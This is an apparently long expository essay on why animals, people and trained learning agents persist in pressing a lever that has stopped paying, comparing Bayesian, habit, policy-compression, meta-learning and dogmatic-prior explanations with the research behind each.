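Two evolutionary models address whether natural selection could favour learners that make this kind of error. Foster and Kokko, in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, derive a condition under which selection favours treating one event as the cause of another. It can favour frequent mistakes if the occasional correct response brings a large enough benefit. Mills gives the example of a mouse that dives underground whenever it hears a rustle. If a dive harms the mouse by 1 unit and a cat would harm it by 1,000,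 it should dive even if only one rustle in 500 is a cat. A mouse that always dives may also never find out how many of the rustles were wind.

Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt's 2011 model adds learning. Katatrepsis' *Evolution of superstition* (2011), a blog post by a colleague of theirs, describes a learner that faces a slot machine with two arms, knows the payoff of only one, and uses Bayesian methods to decide when to explore. Abbott and Sherratt call a choice superstitious if the learner settles on the less profitable arm.

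The lever agent becomes superstitious in the same sense. If it pauses for one step and no pellet comes, its probability that pellets come without pressing falls from 5% to about 2.6%, and it needs 303 steps left to justify another pause. Each further empty pause roughly doubles that requirement, so an agent with 1,000 steps left should pause at most three times. If pellets do come without pressing, one optimal agent in eight will still see none during its three pauses and will needlessly press the lever for the remaining 997 steps. With 200 steps left, the agent should pause only once, and half of such agents will never discover the free pellets.

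The models seem to conflict in one respect. As Mills describes Abbott and Sherratt's results, someone who starts out believing in a lucky charm becomes more likely to see that it doesn't work the more often they carry it. More presses never have this effect on the lever agent. The results differ because the unfamiliar option differs. Someone who already knows how often things go well without the charm can learn whether it works by carrying it, but someone who has always carried it has to leave it at home to find out.

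These models show that good learners can keep repeating useless actions, but they don't show that Skinner's pigeons did so for the same reason. An experimenter who delivers free food also creates a situation in which a reasonable prior is wrong. If pellets require a press in 19 boxes out of 20, a rat that always presses without stopping to check is right in 19 of them, but the experimenter studies it in the one where pellets are free.

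### Whether lapses supply the evidence for nothing

Real animals sometimes scratch, look around or miss the lever instead of pressing it, and they could learn from what happens next without deciding to run a test. This objection is largely correct for the simple lever. If the rat fails to press on 2% of steps, and a pellet comes anyway on half of those steps, it should get its first free pellet after about 100 steps on average. It has a 78% chance of getting one within 150 steps.

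With a 2% lapse rate, a rat that thinks free pellets 5% likely should never pause on purpose. If the pellets are free, its lapses will soon reveal this anyway, so a deliberate pause could only bring the discovery forward, and the expected gain of 0.25 is less than the loss of 0.375. At 5%, deliberate pauses make sense only for an agent that lapses less than about once in 75 steps. The inability to learn is therefore mainly a problem for very consistent agents, such as a program that always takes the action with the highest expected value.

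Lapses are weaker evidence if food sometimes arrives without a press even when the lever matters. Suppose this happens on 10% of steps without a press, whereas food would arrive on 50% of those steps if pressing made no difference. One rewarded lapse then raises the probability that the rat need not press from 5% to only 21%. Two in a row raise it to 57%, and three to 87%. A rat that considers only the next step should stop pressing once this probability exceeds 75%, so it needs at least three rewarded lapses, which take 150 steps on average even if every lapse brings food.

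The rat must also register that it did not press, and that no earlier press produced the pellet. This is harder when outcomes can be delayed, because a reward during a short pause may be the result of the last press. In *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity*, Shanks and Dickinson (1991) found that people pressed a key less and rated it as less effective when its outcome came up to four seconds late.

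In their other experiment, 16 people watched a triangle that flashed from time to time on a screen. They gained three points for every flash, including free flashes that came without a press, and lost one point for every press of the space bar. In three of the two-minute problems, a press made a flash 87.5% likely in that second. Without a press, the chance was 12.5%, 50% or 87.5%. People pressed less as free flashes became more common, even though someone who knew the probabilities should have pressed every second in the first two of these problems, where pressing earned an average of 1.25 and 0.125 points more per second than not pressing.

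The participants evidently paused a lot, because the contingencies they experienced were within about 0.05 of the ones the program specified. They lost points by pausing, but could compare how often the triangle flashed when they acted and when they didn't. Unlike a rat, they had also learned from instructions and a demonstration that the triangle might flash by itself, which gave them a good reason to pause.

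Hannah, Allan and Siegel make a related point in *The consequences of surrendering a degree of freedom to the participant*. The contingency a person experiences in such tasks depends on how often they respond. Someone who presses in 118 of 120 seconds has only two seconds in which to see what happens without a press. If the true chance of a flash without a press is 50%, the rate they observe will be 0% or 100% as often as it is 50%.

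An experimenter can check whether an animal had evidence that food also comes without pressing by counting the seconds in which it did not press. In the schedule with a one in 20 chance per second, a rat that pressed in half the seconds of a 20-minute session would get about 30 pellets in the seconds when it pressed and 30 in the seconds when it did not. If it kept pressing just as much after several such sessions, a lack of pauses could not explain why, and habit would become a more plausible explanation.

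## Habit and other explanations of the same behaviour

Uncertainty about whether a lever still works can justify only a limited number of failed presses. Habit is only one possible explanation for a rat that presses far more than that. The explanations differ in what the agent stores and what changes it, so they predict different behaviour after a break. Some also include an argument that the behaviour is efficient, which makes it harder to classify persistence as either "rational" or "habit".

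### Repetition that strengthens itself

One theory of habit leaves rewards out altogether. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed it in 2019 in *Habits without Values*. For each action in each situation, the agent keeps a habit strength *H*, which it updates at every step:

new H = H + α(a − H)

Here *a* is 1 if the agent took the action and 0 if it did not, and α is a learning rate. The difference in brackets is the action prediction error, which measures how far the agent's behaviour departed from its usual behaviour. A separate goal-directed controller tracks outcomes, and both controllers influence the choice.

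If α is 0.01, a rat's first 100 presses raise *H* from 0 to 0.63. If the feeder then fails and the rat presses another 20 times, *H* rises to 0.70, because an unrewarded press strengthens the habit as much as a rewarded one. The habit weakens only when the rat does something else. The theory therefore predicts that persistence grows with the number of past presses, and that it ends only if the goal-directed controller gets the rat to do something else often enough.

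Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a brain signal that fits the rule. Mice heard a burst of tones and had to go left or right, depending on the pitch, to get a reward. Dopamine rose in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, when the mice moved to make their choice. This response shrank as they learned to make the same movement to the same sound, and it grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change it. When the researchers triggered dopamine release during a movement, the mice gradually came to favour that movement.

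These experiments studied how mice learn a task, and none of them broke the link between action and reward. Greenstreet and colleagues also found in simulations that a learner with only the repetition system never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and kept doing so. When they paired it with a reward-based learner, the two learned faster than the reward-based learner did alone.

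Repetition affects people's choices too. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), Wagner, Frölich and colleagues had 60 people press keys in response to targets on a screen, with 600 milliseconds for each response. In half of the blocks, the targets repeated the same 12-step sequence. Sometimes two targets appeared together, one with an 80% chance of a reward and the other with a 20% chance. Wagner and colleagues estimated the strength of habit by counting how often each key had followed the participant's last two presses. Models in which habit grew with repetition explained the choices better than models in which its strength was constant.

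### Stored values that change slowly

A habit might instead keep a record of how much reward an action has brought, but not of what the reward was or why it came. This is model-free learning. The agent stores a single value *Q* for each action and updates it after each result:

new Q = Q + α(reward − Q)

In an example from Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), your partner asks you to buy toilet paper on the way home. Your usual route has a high stored value because it has always got you home, and that value doesn't change when you get the request. To act on the request, you have to plan a route past a shop.

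After a break, each failed press multiplies the stored value of pressing by 1 − α. Suppose that *Q* matches the lever's average payout when the feeder fails, and that the rat stops once *Q* is no higher than the cost of a press, 0.1. The number of failures it accepts is then as follows, with the short-sighted Bayesian agent for comparison:

| Agent | Lever used to pay half the time | Lever used to pay every time |
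|---|---|---|
| Stored values, α = 0.2 | 8 | 11 |
| Stored values, α = 0.1 | 16 | 22 |
| Stored values, α = 0.01 | 161 | 230 |
| Bayesian, *h* = 0.01 | 8 | 1 |

If a lever used to give a reward half the time, a stored-value agent with the right learning rate quits at exactly the same point as the Bayesian agent. If the lever always gave a reward, the stored-value agent takes longer to quit, because its stored value has further to fall. Animals usually do the opposite and quit sooner when the reward was constant than when it was intermittent, which is called the partial reinforcement effect, so this simple rule can't fully explain their persistence.

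An animal might have both stored values and the ability to plan. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the system with the less uncertain estimates controls behaviour. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so it should be in control early in training. Stored values need more experience but much less computation. After long training they are based on plenty of evidence, while planning still suffers from calculation errors, so control passes to the stored values.

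After long training, the slower system would therefore control a rat's behaviour when the feeder failed. How long the rat persisted would depend on α and on how soon the failures made the stored values uncertain enough for planning to take over again.

### Saving on complexity

A rat might know that a lever is broken and still press it sometimes, because treating every situation differently takes memory. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure this demand by how much the agent's action depends on its situation. An agent that does the same thing everywhere needs no information about where it is. If there is a limit on how much information the agent can use, the best it can do is to choose each action with a probability proportional to

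P(action) × exp(β × Q)

where *P*(action) is how often the agent takes the action across all situations, and *Q* is the action's expected reward in this one. A higher β means more capacity.

Suppose a rat visits many levers, most of which work, and presses 95% of the time. It knows that the lever in front of it is broken, so a press is worth 0.1 less than waiting. The odds that it presses anyway are 19 × exp(−0.1β), so the probability is 87% if β is 10, 49% if β is 30 and 11% if β is 50. The rat would learn nothing new from more failed presses. It will press less if broken levers become common enough to lower *P*(press), or if pressing becomes worse relative to waiting. With β still at 10, the probability would fall below one in 1,000 if a press were worth 1 less than waiting instead of 0.1 less.

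Lai and Gershman tested the idea on 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. People favoured the keys they used most often overall, and this bias was stronger when they had more to remember. Under time pressure, their choices depended less on the picture and the bias grew. Models without a penalty on complexity could not explain these results. No action in these tasks stopped working, so the results are evidence of a general bias towards frequent actions.

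Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, applied a similar idea to a broken link. Their agent consisted of two small recurrent networks. A control network chose the actions, and a default network learned to imitate it while staying as simple as possible. Together they maximised

reward − λ × (complexity of the default + deviation of the control network from the default)

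where λ sets how much simplicity matters. The agent chose between a lever that paid 1 on half of its presses and "leisure", which always paid 0.1. After between 100 and 2,000 trials, the lever stopped paying, and the agent had 750 trials in the changed task. The more training it had received, the more likely it was to be still pressing at the end. Removing the default network weakened this effect. (Moskovitz and colleagues call this version contingency degradation, but leisure still paid only 0.1, so it was a broken link.)

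These payoffs are the same as those at the rat's lever, since giving up 0.1 of leisure is equivalent to losing 0.1 on each press. A forward-looking Bayesian agent would still press after 100 failures in a row only if it believed that levers break less than about once in 10¹⁵ presses. A couple of thousand trials can't justify such a belief, so something else must explain heavy pressing after hundreds of failures.

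The control network kept pressing the lever because it was penalised for deviating from the default network. In this simulation the penalty's weight was 0.1, the same as the reward for leisure. If the default never changed, the best compromise for the control network would be to press with the default's odds multiplied by exp(−0.1/0.1), or about 0.37. With a default that pressed 99% of the time, it would do best to press 97% of the time, even though pressing earned nothing. But the default gradually follows the control network, so both can slowly come to press less.

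The simulation was an early demonstration of a mechanism and used only five hidden units in each network. Moskovitz and colleagues modelled it on earlier reports that long training makes animals slower to adjust. People may not show this effect. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports three preregistered experiments in which some participants received three days of extra training before the task changed so that pressing a key made the reward less likely. These participants reduced their pressing as much as those with less training.

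### Liking the action itself

A rat might press partly because it likes pressing. If a press is worth *u* to it apart from any food, the short-sighted rule becomes

p × x + u > c

A rat with *u* = 0.09 behaves as if the penalty for each press were 0.01 instead of 0.1, so it stops after 12 failures instead of 8. If *u* is above 0.1, it never stops, and it is right not to, because every press gives it something it wants. The ladder-climbing video-game agent that Marklund's team described is an example, because its reward function gave it reward for standing on the ladder.

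The rat may instead like something the press produces, such as a click that used to come just before the pellet. If the click is pleasant only because food followed it, its value should decline after the break as a stored value would, but a liking that never depended on food should last.

An observer could easily mistake liking an action for habit. If a rat liked pressing a lever for its own sake, making the food worthless would not change that liking. The rat could keep pressing, and so fail a devaluation test, because it wanted to press. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found signs of a similar mistake in people, whose behaviour could look habitual when they still wanted the supposedly devalued outcome.

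### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An agent can also persist because it draws the wrong conclusion from its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this error in sequence models, which are programs, such as language models, that learn from recorded data to predict what comes next.

In one example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without that information. It picks a box at random, since the expert chose each one half the time. But in the recordings, the expert found the prize every time they opened box 1, so after choosing box 1 the model assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being there, although the true probability is still one half.

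At the lever, this error can make failures increase the agent's confidence. Suppose the expert can see the feeder and presses 99% of the time when it works and 1% of the time when it is broken. A model that can't see the feeder imitates the expert. After each action and its result, it updates its belief by

P(state given action and result) ∝ P(state) × P(action given state) × P(result given state and action)

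The correct update leaves out the middle factor, because the model chose the action itself without access to the state. If we ignore the chance of a new break, a failed press should halve the odds that the lever works. But the model also multiplies those odds by 99, because the expert was 99 times more likely to press the lever when it worked than when it was broken. Each failed press then raises the odds by a factor of about 50.

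When a working lever gives a reward half the time, each failure raises the model's confidence that the lever works if the expert was more than twice as likely to press a working lever as a broken one. If the expert was only 1.5 times as likely, confidence falls, but the same drop takes about 2.4 times as many failures as it should. The model also treats a single chance wait as strong evidence that the lever is broken, so it may abandon a lever that works.

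Ortega and colleagues show that the model avoids the error if it treats its own actions as interventions, which provide information only through their effects. To do this, it has to know what causes what in its task. They also show that the right kind of training signal can teach a model to treat its actions this way. The error doesn't arise if the agent can observe the hidden state, and standard reinforcement learning avoids it because it never treats the agent's actions as data to be explained. The error is therefore mainly a problem for agents that learn by imitation.

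### Whether a habit can be rational

Some of these theories present habit as a good way to choose actions. Daw and colleagues propose that stored values take over when they are likely to be more accurate. In policy compression, repetition is part of the best policy that a limited agent can have. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that even a repetition system that ignores rewards comes to store something like long-term value, because the animal first took those actions in pursuit of reward. Such a system also protects a good routine from a short run of bad luck.

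*Balancing control* (2021) goes further and treats habit as part of Bayesian inference. Its agent faces a POMDP and has a prior over courses of action. Schwöbel, Marković and colleagues (2024), in *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times based on Bayesian contextual behavioral control*, restate the rule:

P(action given that the agent wants reward) ∝ P(action) × P(reward given action)

The first factor on the right is the habit, a prior over actions, and the second is what the agent knows about outcomes. *Everything is connected* explains that, in a model of this type, the prior gains one count for an action each time the agent chooses it, whatever the outcome. Suppose a rat starts with one count each for pressing and waiting, then presses 99 times. The prior now favours pressing by 100 to 1. If the feeder fails and the rat's knowledge comes to favour waiting by 10 to 1, the odds are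 still 10 to 1 that it will press. If it had started with 1,000 counts for each action, the same 99 presses would barely change the prior, and the odds would be about 9 to 1 that it would wait.

The agent in *Balancing control* learns a separate prior for each context and has to infer which context it is in. In simulations, it reproduced several findings from experiments on devaluation, extinction and renewal. In such an agent, habit and belief both contribute to the same press. If it wrongly believes that the old context still holds, it will act on the old habit, and *Meta-control of the exploration-exploitation dilemma emerges from probabilistic inference* suggests that such mistakes might partly explain harmful habits. Participants in Wagner and colleagues' study also adjusted their habits to the context, relying on the learned sequence when it led to the better-paying key and holding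 it back when it led to the worse-paying one.

So an agent can be partly rational and partly habitual, but using Bayes' rule does not make every choice in this model rational. A prior about how often levers break can be right or wrong about the world, whereas the prior over actions records the rat's own behaviour. At first the rat presses because food comes, so the count is a simple summary of good reasons that the rat may have forgotten. Later it presses partly because the count is high, and each press raises the count without adding a new reason to press. This is similar to the mistake of the model that opened box 1 and inferred that the prize must be there.

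A high count can still save time. In the 2024 model of Schwöbel and colleagues, the agent draws possible actions from its prior, evaluates each one, and stops when it is certain enough. A rat whose prior favours pressing the lever over waiting by 100 to 1 would rarely evaluate waiting, so it would respond quickly while the lever works but be slow to change once it stops working. More time to think would not remove the bias, because the procedure settles on the product of habit and knowledge.

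### What "rational" can mean here

It helps to separate three standards that a persisting agent might meet.

An agent is Bayes-optimal if it acts rationally given its beliefs. The forward-looking agent that presses again after 13 failures at *h* = 0.01 meets this standard. It would stop if it learned for certain that the feeder was permanently disconnected.

An agent can also be rational given limited computation. A compressed agent that presses a lever it knows to be broken gives up reward on that press, but its policy as a whole is still optimal among the policies simple enough for it to use. Because the agent already knows the lever is broken, more capacity would change its behaviour but learning more about the lever would not.

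Finally, a habit can be useful only on average. Suppose a habit saves a rat the equivalent of 0.05 pellets in deliberation on each press. Over 1,000 presses of a working lever, it saves 50 pellets. If it then leads to 200 useless presses, which lose 20 pellets, the rat is still 30 ahead. But the rat would have been further ahead if it had dropped the habit when the lever stopped working, so the habit's overall benefit does not justify those 200 presses.

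Moskovitz and colleagues defend their agent's persistence in this last way. Their agents learned new tasks that resembled earlier ones faster than agents without the penalty on complexity did. For example, an agent trained to reach some squares of a grid needed fewer attempts to find the shortest path to the others. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024), the agent also tended to repeat its earlier choices regardless of reward, as rats do, while an agent trained only for reward did not. Moskovitz and colleagues accept that the same mechanism can do harm in a particular case, and they compare a contingency change after long training to an environment designed to exploit the agent's weakness.

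A habit can therefore be rational in the sense that it is good to have, but whether it is efficient is a separate question from what causes a particular press. A rat that presses a working lever out of habit may be making the best possible choice without using any belief about food. If the lever then breaks, the same habit produces presses that the rat's beliefs may no longer support.

Defending persistence as rational because computation is limited requires independent evidence, for the same reason that defending it with a prior does. If thinking is assumed to take enough effort, almost any amount of persistence comes out as optimal. Lai and Gershman's experiment is useful here because they used time limits to change how much people could process, and predicted the effect on their choices in advance. Without a manipulation like that, a researcher can't estimate an animal's capacity from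 its persistence and then use that estimate to explain the persistence.

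## Whether trained recurrent agents are Bayes-optimal, and for which prior

Researchers can only estimate how often a rat expects levers to break. When a program learns in simulation, the code sets the hazard rate, or how often levers break, so researchers can calculate how long the program should keep pressing a lever that has stopped working. Trained programs are therefore a cleaner test of the theory than animals, provided that training produces behaviour that is optimal under the theory.

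The programs that matter here are meta-learned agents. During training, such an agent meets many thousands of levers, one after another, while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. After training the weights stay fixed, and the agent can adapt to a new lever only through its memory. In a recurrent network, the same function runs at every step:

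(choice, new memory) = f(last action, last result, old memory)

### Why training on many tasks should lead to Bayesian behaviour

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argue that this kind of training pushes an agent towards Bayes-optimal behaviour. Suppose the training program draws each lever at random, including the moment at which it will break. Training looks for weights that make this sum as large as possible:

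sum over all levers of P(lever) × (average reward from that lever)

A Bayesian agent maximises the same sum, with P(lever) as its prior. In training, P(lever) is how often the program draws that lever. The computer can't try every possible lever, so it averages over a large random sample.

The network's input doesn't show which lever it has. It has to treat levers that have produced the same results alike, so the best it can do is make the choice that works best on average across them. In training, these levers already turn up in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. If *h* is 0.01, for example, about 98% of the training levers that fail once right after a pellet will still be working. The network only needs to learn which choice earns more after one failure, which it can do without applying the rule.

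To do this after any history, its memory has to keep everything about the past that matters for the future. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. At the lever, the number of failures since the last pellet is enough. Ortega and colleagues give the example of predicting the tosses of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything. After *t* tosses, the correct prediction is

P(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (t + 2)

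so the order of the tosses doesn't matter. They trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. Its memory states formed nearly the same grid as the theory predicts, in which heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same place.

The result depends on the training objective. If the trainer instead teaches the network to imitate an expert who knows whether each lever works, the training ideally produces a Thompson sampler, which presses with a probability equal to its belief that the lever works. At *h* = 0.01, it would press about 43% of the time after six failures in a row and about 15% of the time after eight. The forward-looking agent, with the same prior, would press every time until the fourteenth failure.

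### A first test, in which nothing breaks

The argument assumes that training finds the best weights. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues made the first detailed check of this assumption in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They chose 14 small tasks for which they could calculate the exact solution. In ten, the network predicted the next item in a random series, such as coin tosses, and in the other four it chose between the two arms of a slot machine. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and they trained ten networks on each task.

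The trained networks' predictions were almost identical to the exact ones, and in the slot-machine tasks the networks earned practically as much as an optimal player. In Mikulik and colleagues' example episodes, the networks still did well up to step 30, although the training episodes had ended at step 20.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the two kinds of agent. They fed both the same history, then trained a small network to translate one agent's memory into the other's. If the translated memory is close to the second agent's real memory and leads to the same output, the second agent can simulate the first. The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the trained networks simulated the Bayes-optimal agent less well. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need. The Bayes-optimal agent has one memory state for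 two heads and a tail in any order, while a network may have several, and a translation from that one state can't recover which of them the network is in.

Good translation of memory states is weak evidence by itself, because even untrained networks often passed that part of the test in the slot-machine tasks. An untrained recurrent network tends to reach a different memory state for every history, and a flexible enough translator can work out the right belief from that state. The match between outputs is stronger evidence.

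Mikulik and colleagues compared earnings in the slot-machine tasks because several policies can be equally good. But earnings are not very sensitive to persistence. At our lever with *h* = 0.01, an agent that quits after 14 failures earns 38.2 after a pellet, while one that quits after 24 earns 37.3, so ten useless presses reduce earnings by only about 2%.

For the same reason, we can't expect training to get the number exactly right. After 13 failures, one more press has about a 0.27% chance of bringing a pellet. Including the later earnings a pellet would make possible, the press gains 0.004 on average, but the result varies so much that the network would have to reach this point about a million times before the gain stood out clearly from the noise. After eight failures, another press gains about 2.9, which is far easier to learn. A well-trained network should therefore persist longer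 than the short-sighted agent, but it could easily miss the optimum by a few presses.

The more serious limitation is that no arm ever broke in these 14 tasks. The program drew each arm's payout rate at the start of an episode and kept it fixed throughout. An agent that is optimal for such a world treats every losing streak as evidence about a fixed rate. If an arm has paid on all of its first ten pulls, the agent should estimate its rate at 11/12, and it takes ten failures to bring the estimate down to one half. If the arm has paid 100 times out of 100, it takes 100 failures. This would be a bad way to respond in a world where arms break. Vertechi's mice responded in a similar way at first but stopped doing so after about a week of training.

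### What the memory holds

A network might learn to track beliefs without being trained to choose actions. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks only to predict future reward, in simulated versions of two experiments with mice. In both experiments, a reward followed an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds, except that in one of them no reward came on 10% of trials.

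The second experiment is a little like the lever, because the longer the mouse waits without a reward, the more likely it is that none is coming. By the time half of the rewards that do come would have arrived, the chance of no reward has risen from 10% to 18%. A late reward should therefore be more surprising than an early one. If the reward always comes, a late one should be less surprising, because the mouse expects it more strongly as time passes. Dopamine activity in mice had shown both patterns, and the trained networks' prediction errors did too.

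Hennig and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the correct beliefs about 25 hidden states from weighted sums of the networks' activity. After training, these sums accounted for 61% of the variation in beliefs in the first experiment and 67% in the second. The figures for untrained networks were 38% and 41%, so training added about 25 percentage points. This increase is more impressive because the networks were trained only to predict a single number, the reward. But small networks could predict reward well with a less belief-like memory, so good performance doesn't require a full set of beliefs. The tasks were also Pavlovian, so the networks had no action to persist in.

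*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) treated the identity of the task as the hidden state of a POMDP and compared the behaviour of two agents. One kept its memory between attempts at the same task. The other lost its memory after each attempt, but after the first attempt the experimenters told it which task it was in. If the first agent's memory serves as a belief about the task, the two should do equally well, and they did. In a two-armed bandit task where one arm always gave a reward, both agents picked an arm at random on the first pull and the rewarding arm on the other nine.

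This is consistent with the theory, but it's a very easy case. A single pull reveals which arm gives the reward, so the agent's belief goes from one half to certainty in one step. The lever is harder because the agent never becomes certain and has to lower its belief by the right amount after each failure.

### Agents trained on options that change

Agents can learn to expect change if their training contains it. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) trained a network with 48 memory units to choose between two actions whose chances of reward added up to one. The better action stayed the same in some stretches of training, while in others the better and worse actions swapped with a probability of 0.2 on each trial. The network received no signal marking which kind of stretch it was in.

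Wang and colleagues then fixed the weights and tested the network on alternating stable and volatile periods. It learned faster from each result in the volatile periods, as people do in the same task and as a Bayesian learner should. About 37% of the memory units tracked the current volatility. The network's choices adapted thousands of times faster than training had changed its weights, so the adaptation must have come from memory.

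This is direct evidence that a trained network can acquire something that works like an estimate of the hazard rate. It is weaker evidence about the value of information, because the two actions' chances of reward always summed to one. The network could learn equally well from either action which was better, so it never had to go back to a bad option to find out whether that option had recovered.

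The training also discounted future rewards heavily. A reward one step later counted a tenth as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps later a hundredth as much. With this discounting, the optimal agent at our lever would quit after eight failures, just like the short-sighted one. The optimal behavior for a trained agent therefore depends on the discounting in its training as well as on the levers it met there.

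Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, included a task much closer to the lever. Each of two arms switched at random, independently of the other, between two states with different chances of reward, which amounts to two levers that can break and be repaired. Standard recurrent agents came close to the best possible total reward in all three versions they tried.

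However, the standard agents' memories matched the correct beliefs poorly. In the translation test, as in 2020, the network's memory could not be reconstructed from the belief alone. Kuo and colleagues improved the match by training part of the network to predict the next observation and reward, and giving the part that chooses actions only the resulting compact summary.

In the bandits that changed, both kinds of agent earned nearly as much as possible, so the unneeded information in the standard agent's memory did little harm. The predictive agents had an advantage when getting information meant giving up reward. One such task had ten ordinary arms, of which one gave a reward of 5 and the rest gave 1, and an eleventh arm whose small reward encoded the number of the best arm. The standard agents learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use the information, and only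 the predictive agents learned the optimal policy.

The result was similar in a task where an agent can listen at two doors before opening one, and one door hides a treasure while the other hides a tiger. When the tiger moved and the sounds were unreliable, only the predictive agents got close to the optimum. The forward-looking agent's last six lever presses also lose food on average and are worthwhile only for the information they provide, so standard training seems most likely to go wrong on those presses.

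### When training moves away from the best policy

Mikulik and colleagues found that Bayes-optimal behaviour was a fixed point of training in their tasks. They add that this holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, gives an example in which the first condition is nearly met and training still goes wrong.

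The agent in the example tries to keep a visible quantity close to zero while a hidden one keeps pushing it away. It pushes back in proportion to what it sees, and has to learn only how hard to push. The best policy of this form has a loss 10.4% higher than an ideal controller's. But following the average training update leads the agent to push about 15 times too hard, which makes its loss 35% higher than that of the best policy of this form.

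The agent learns with a standard actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their long-run costs. The visible quantity fluctuates persistently, and the critic has no way to attribute this to a hidden cause. Instead, it overestimates how steeply the cost rises as the quantity gets larger by a factor of 15, and the actor responds by pushing harder. In six simulations that started at the best policy, every agent moved away from it. Gözel doesn't claim that they would reach the calculated resting point, and after 1.2 million steps they were still well short of it.

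The excess cost fell from about a third to one percent when the learner used actual costs over enough future steps before relying on the critic's estimate. Giving the agent its last 32 observations did not help, although they contained enough information to estimate the hidden quantity.

These agents had no recurrent memory and trained on one task, so the 35% can't be used to estimate how far a meta-learned agent would be from its optimum. But the example does show a gap in the argument from training. A recurrent agent that tracks the right belief gives its critic the missing information, but at the start of training it doesn't yet track that belief and has to learn to from the critic's biased estimates. Kuo's results suggest that this learning often works well enough when rewards are frequent and less well when the agent has to seek information.

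Some agents also keep using old information even when told it is out of date. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a maze with a series of junctions. Before each junction, the agent sees a cue to turn left or right, which replaces the previous cue. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. In a second set of tasks, coloured cubes jump to new places and the agent has to update its map.

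An agent that follows the old cue behaves much like a rat that keeps pressing a dead lever, but uncertainty doesn't justify its behavior, because the new cue is explicit. The older recurrent designs did best on these tasks. Agents with more elaborate memory structures succeeded only under narrow conditions, and agents based on transformers, the design behind most language models, often failed at anything harder than retaining a cue. The result is therefore mainly evidence against designs other than the recurrent ones this argument is about, but we shouldn't assume that evidence from recurrent agents applies to every agent with a memory.

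### The objection that some prior makes any behaviour optimal

Even if a trained agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian, a critic can object that calling it Bayes-optimal is uninformative, because almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a strong version of this claim for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some prior probability to every environment a computer could simulate and then maximises expected reward. They constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, with which AIXI may fail to learn to act well despite giving all these environments some probability.

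The dogmatic prior can be built around any policy that a computer can follow, such as always pressing the lever. It gives a weight of 1/2 to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. It gives a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number, to the normal mixture of worlds. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so no result can change the odds between them. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure that departing from the policy would end its reward forever.

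Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so departing can be worth at most

ε / (1 + ε)

which is just under 0.01. The agent therefore sticks to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 per step on average by doing so.

The trap works the same way as free pellets, but with a more extreme prior. The dogma is harder to sustain when the lever is broken, because failed presses reduce what the agent expects to earn by continuing. Once that expectation falls to ε, the agent has little to lose by trying something else. But Leike and Hutter also prove that if the agent's lifetime is finite, one can choose ε small enough that the dogma holds in every history the agent could encounter. Every policy is then the only optimal one under some prior, including the policy of pressing a dead lever until the end.

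*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) generalises the construction by pairing each possible environment with a punishing version that has a much higher prior probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that forcing the agent to explore, for instance through Thompson sampling, can help. However, this makes the dogmatic agent act against its prior, under which exploring has a very low expected value.

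Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a second source of ambiguity. They describe an agent as a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all its errors and biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't remove the ambiguity.

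A rat that keeps pressing a dead lever may want food and plan well, but mistakenly believe the lever still works. It may simply want to press, or it may hate pressing and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would suit it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the last explanation adds little complexity, because putting a minus sign on both the reward and the planner turns a description of a rat that wants food and plans sensibly into its exact opposite. They also argue that the simplest descriptions of all include useless ones, such as a rat that wants nothing and just presses. To work out what the rat wants, an observer has to make assumptions about it that its behaviour alone can't support.

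For animals, evolution might supply such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the idea that apparent biases were optimal in some ancestral range of environments, given limits on computation. They consider this idea extremely difficult to apply in practice, and point out that it assumes people's goals roughly match evolution's, which is certainly false.
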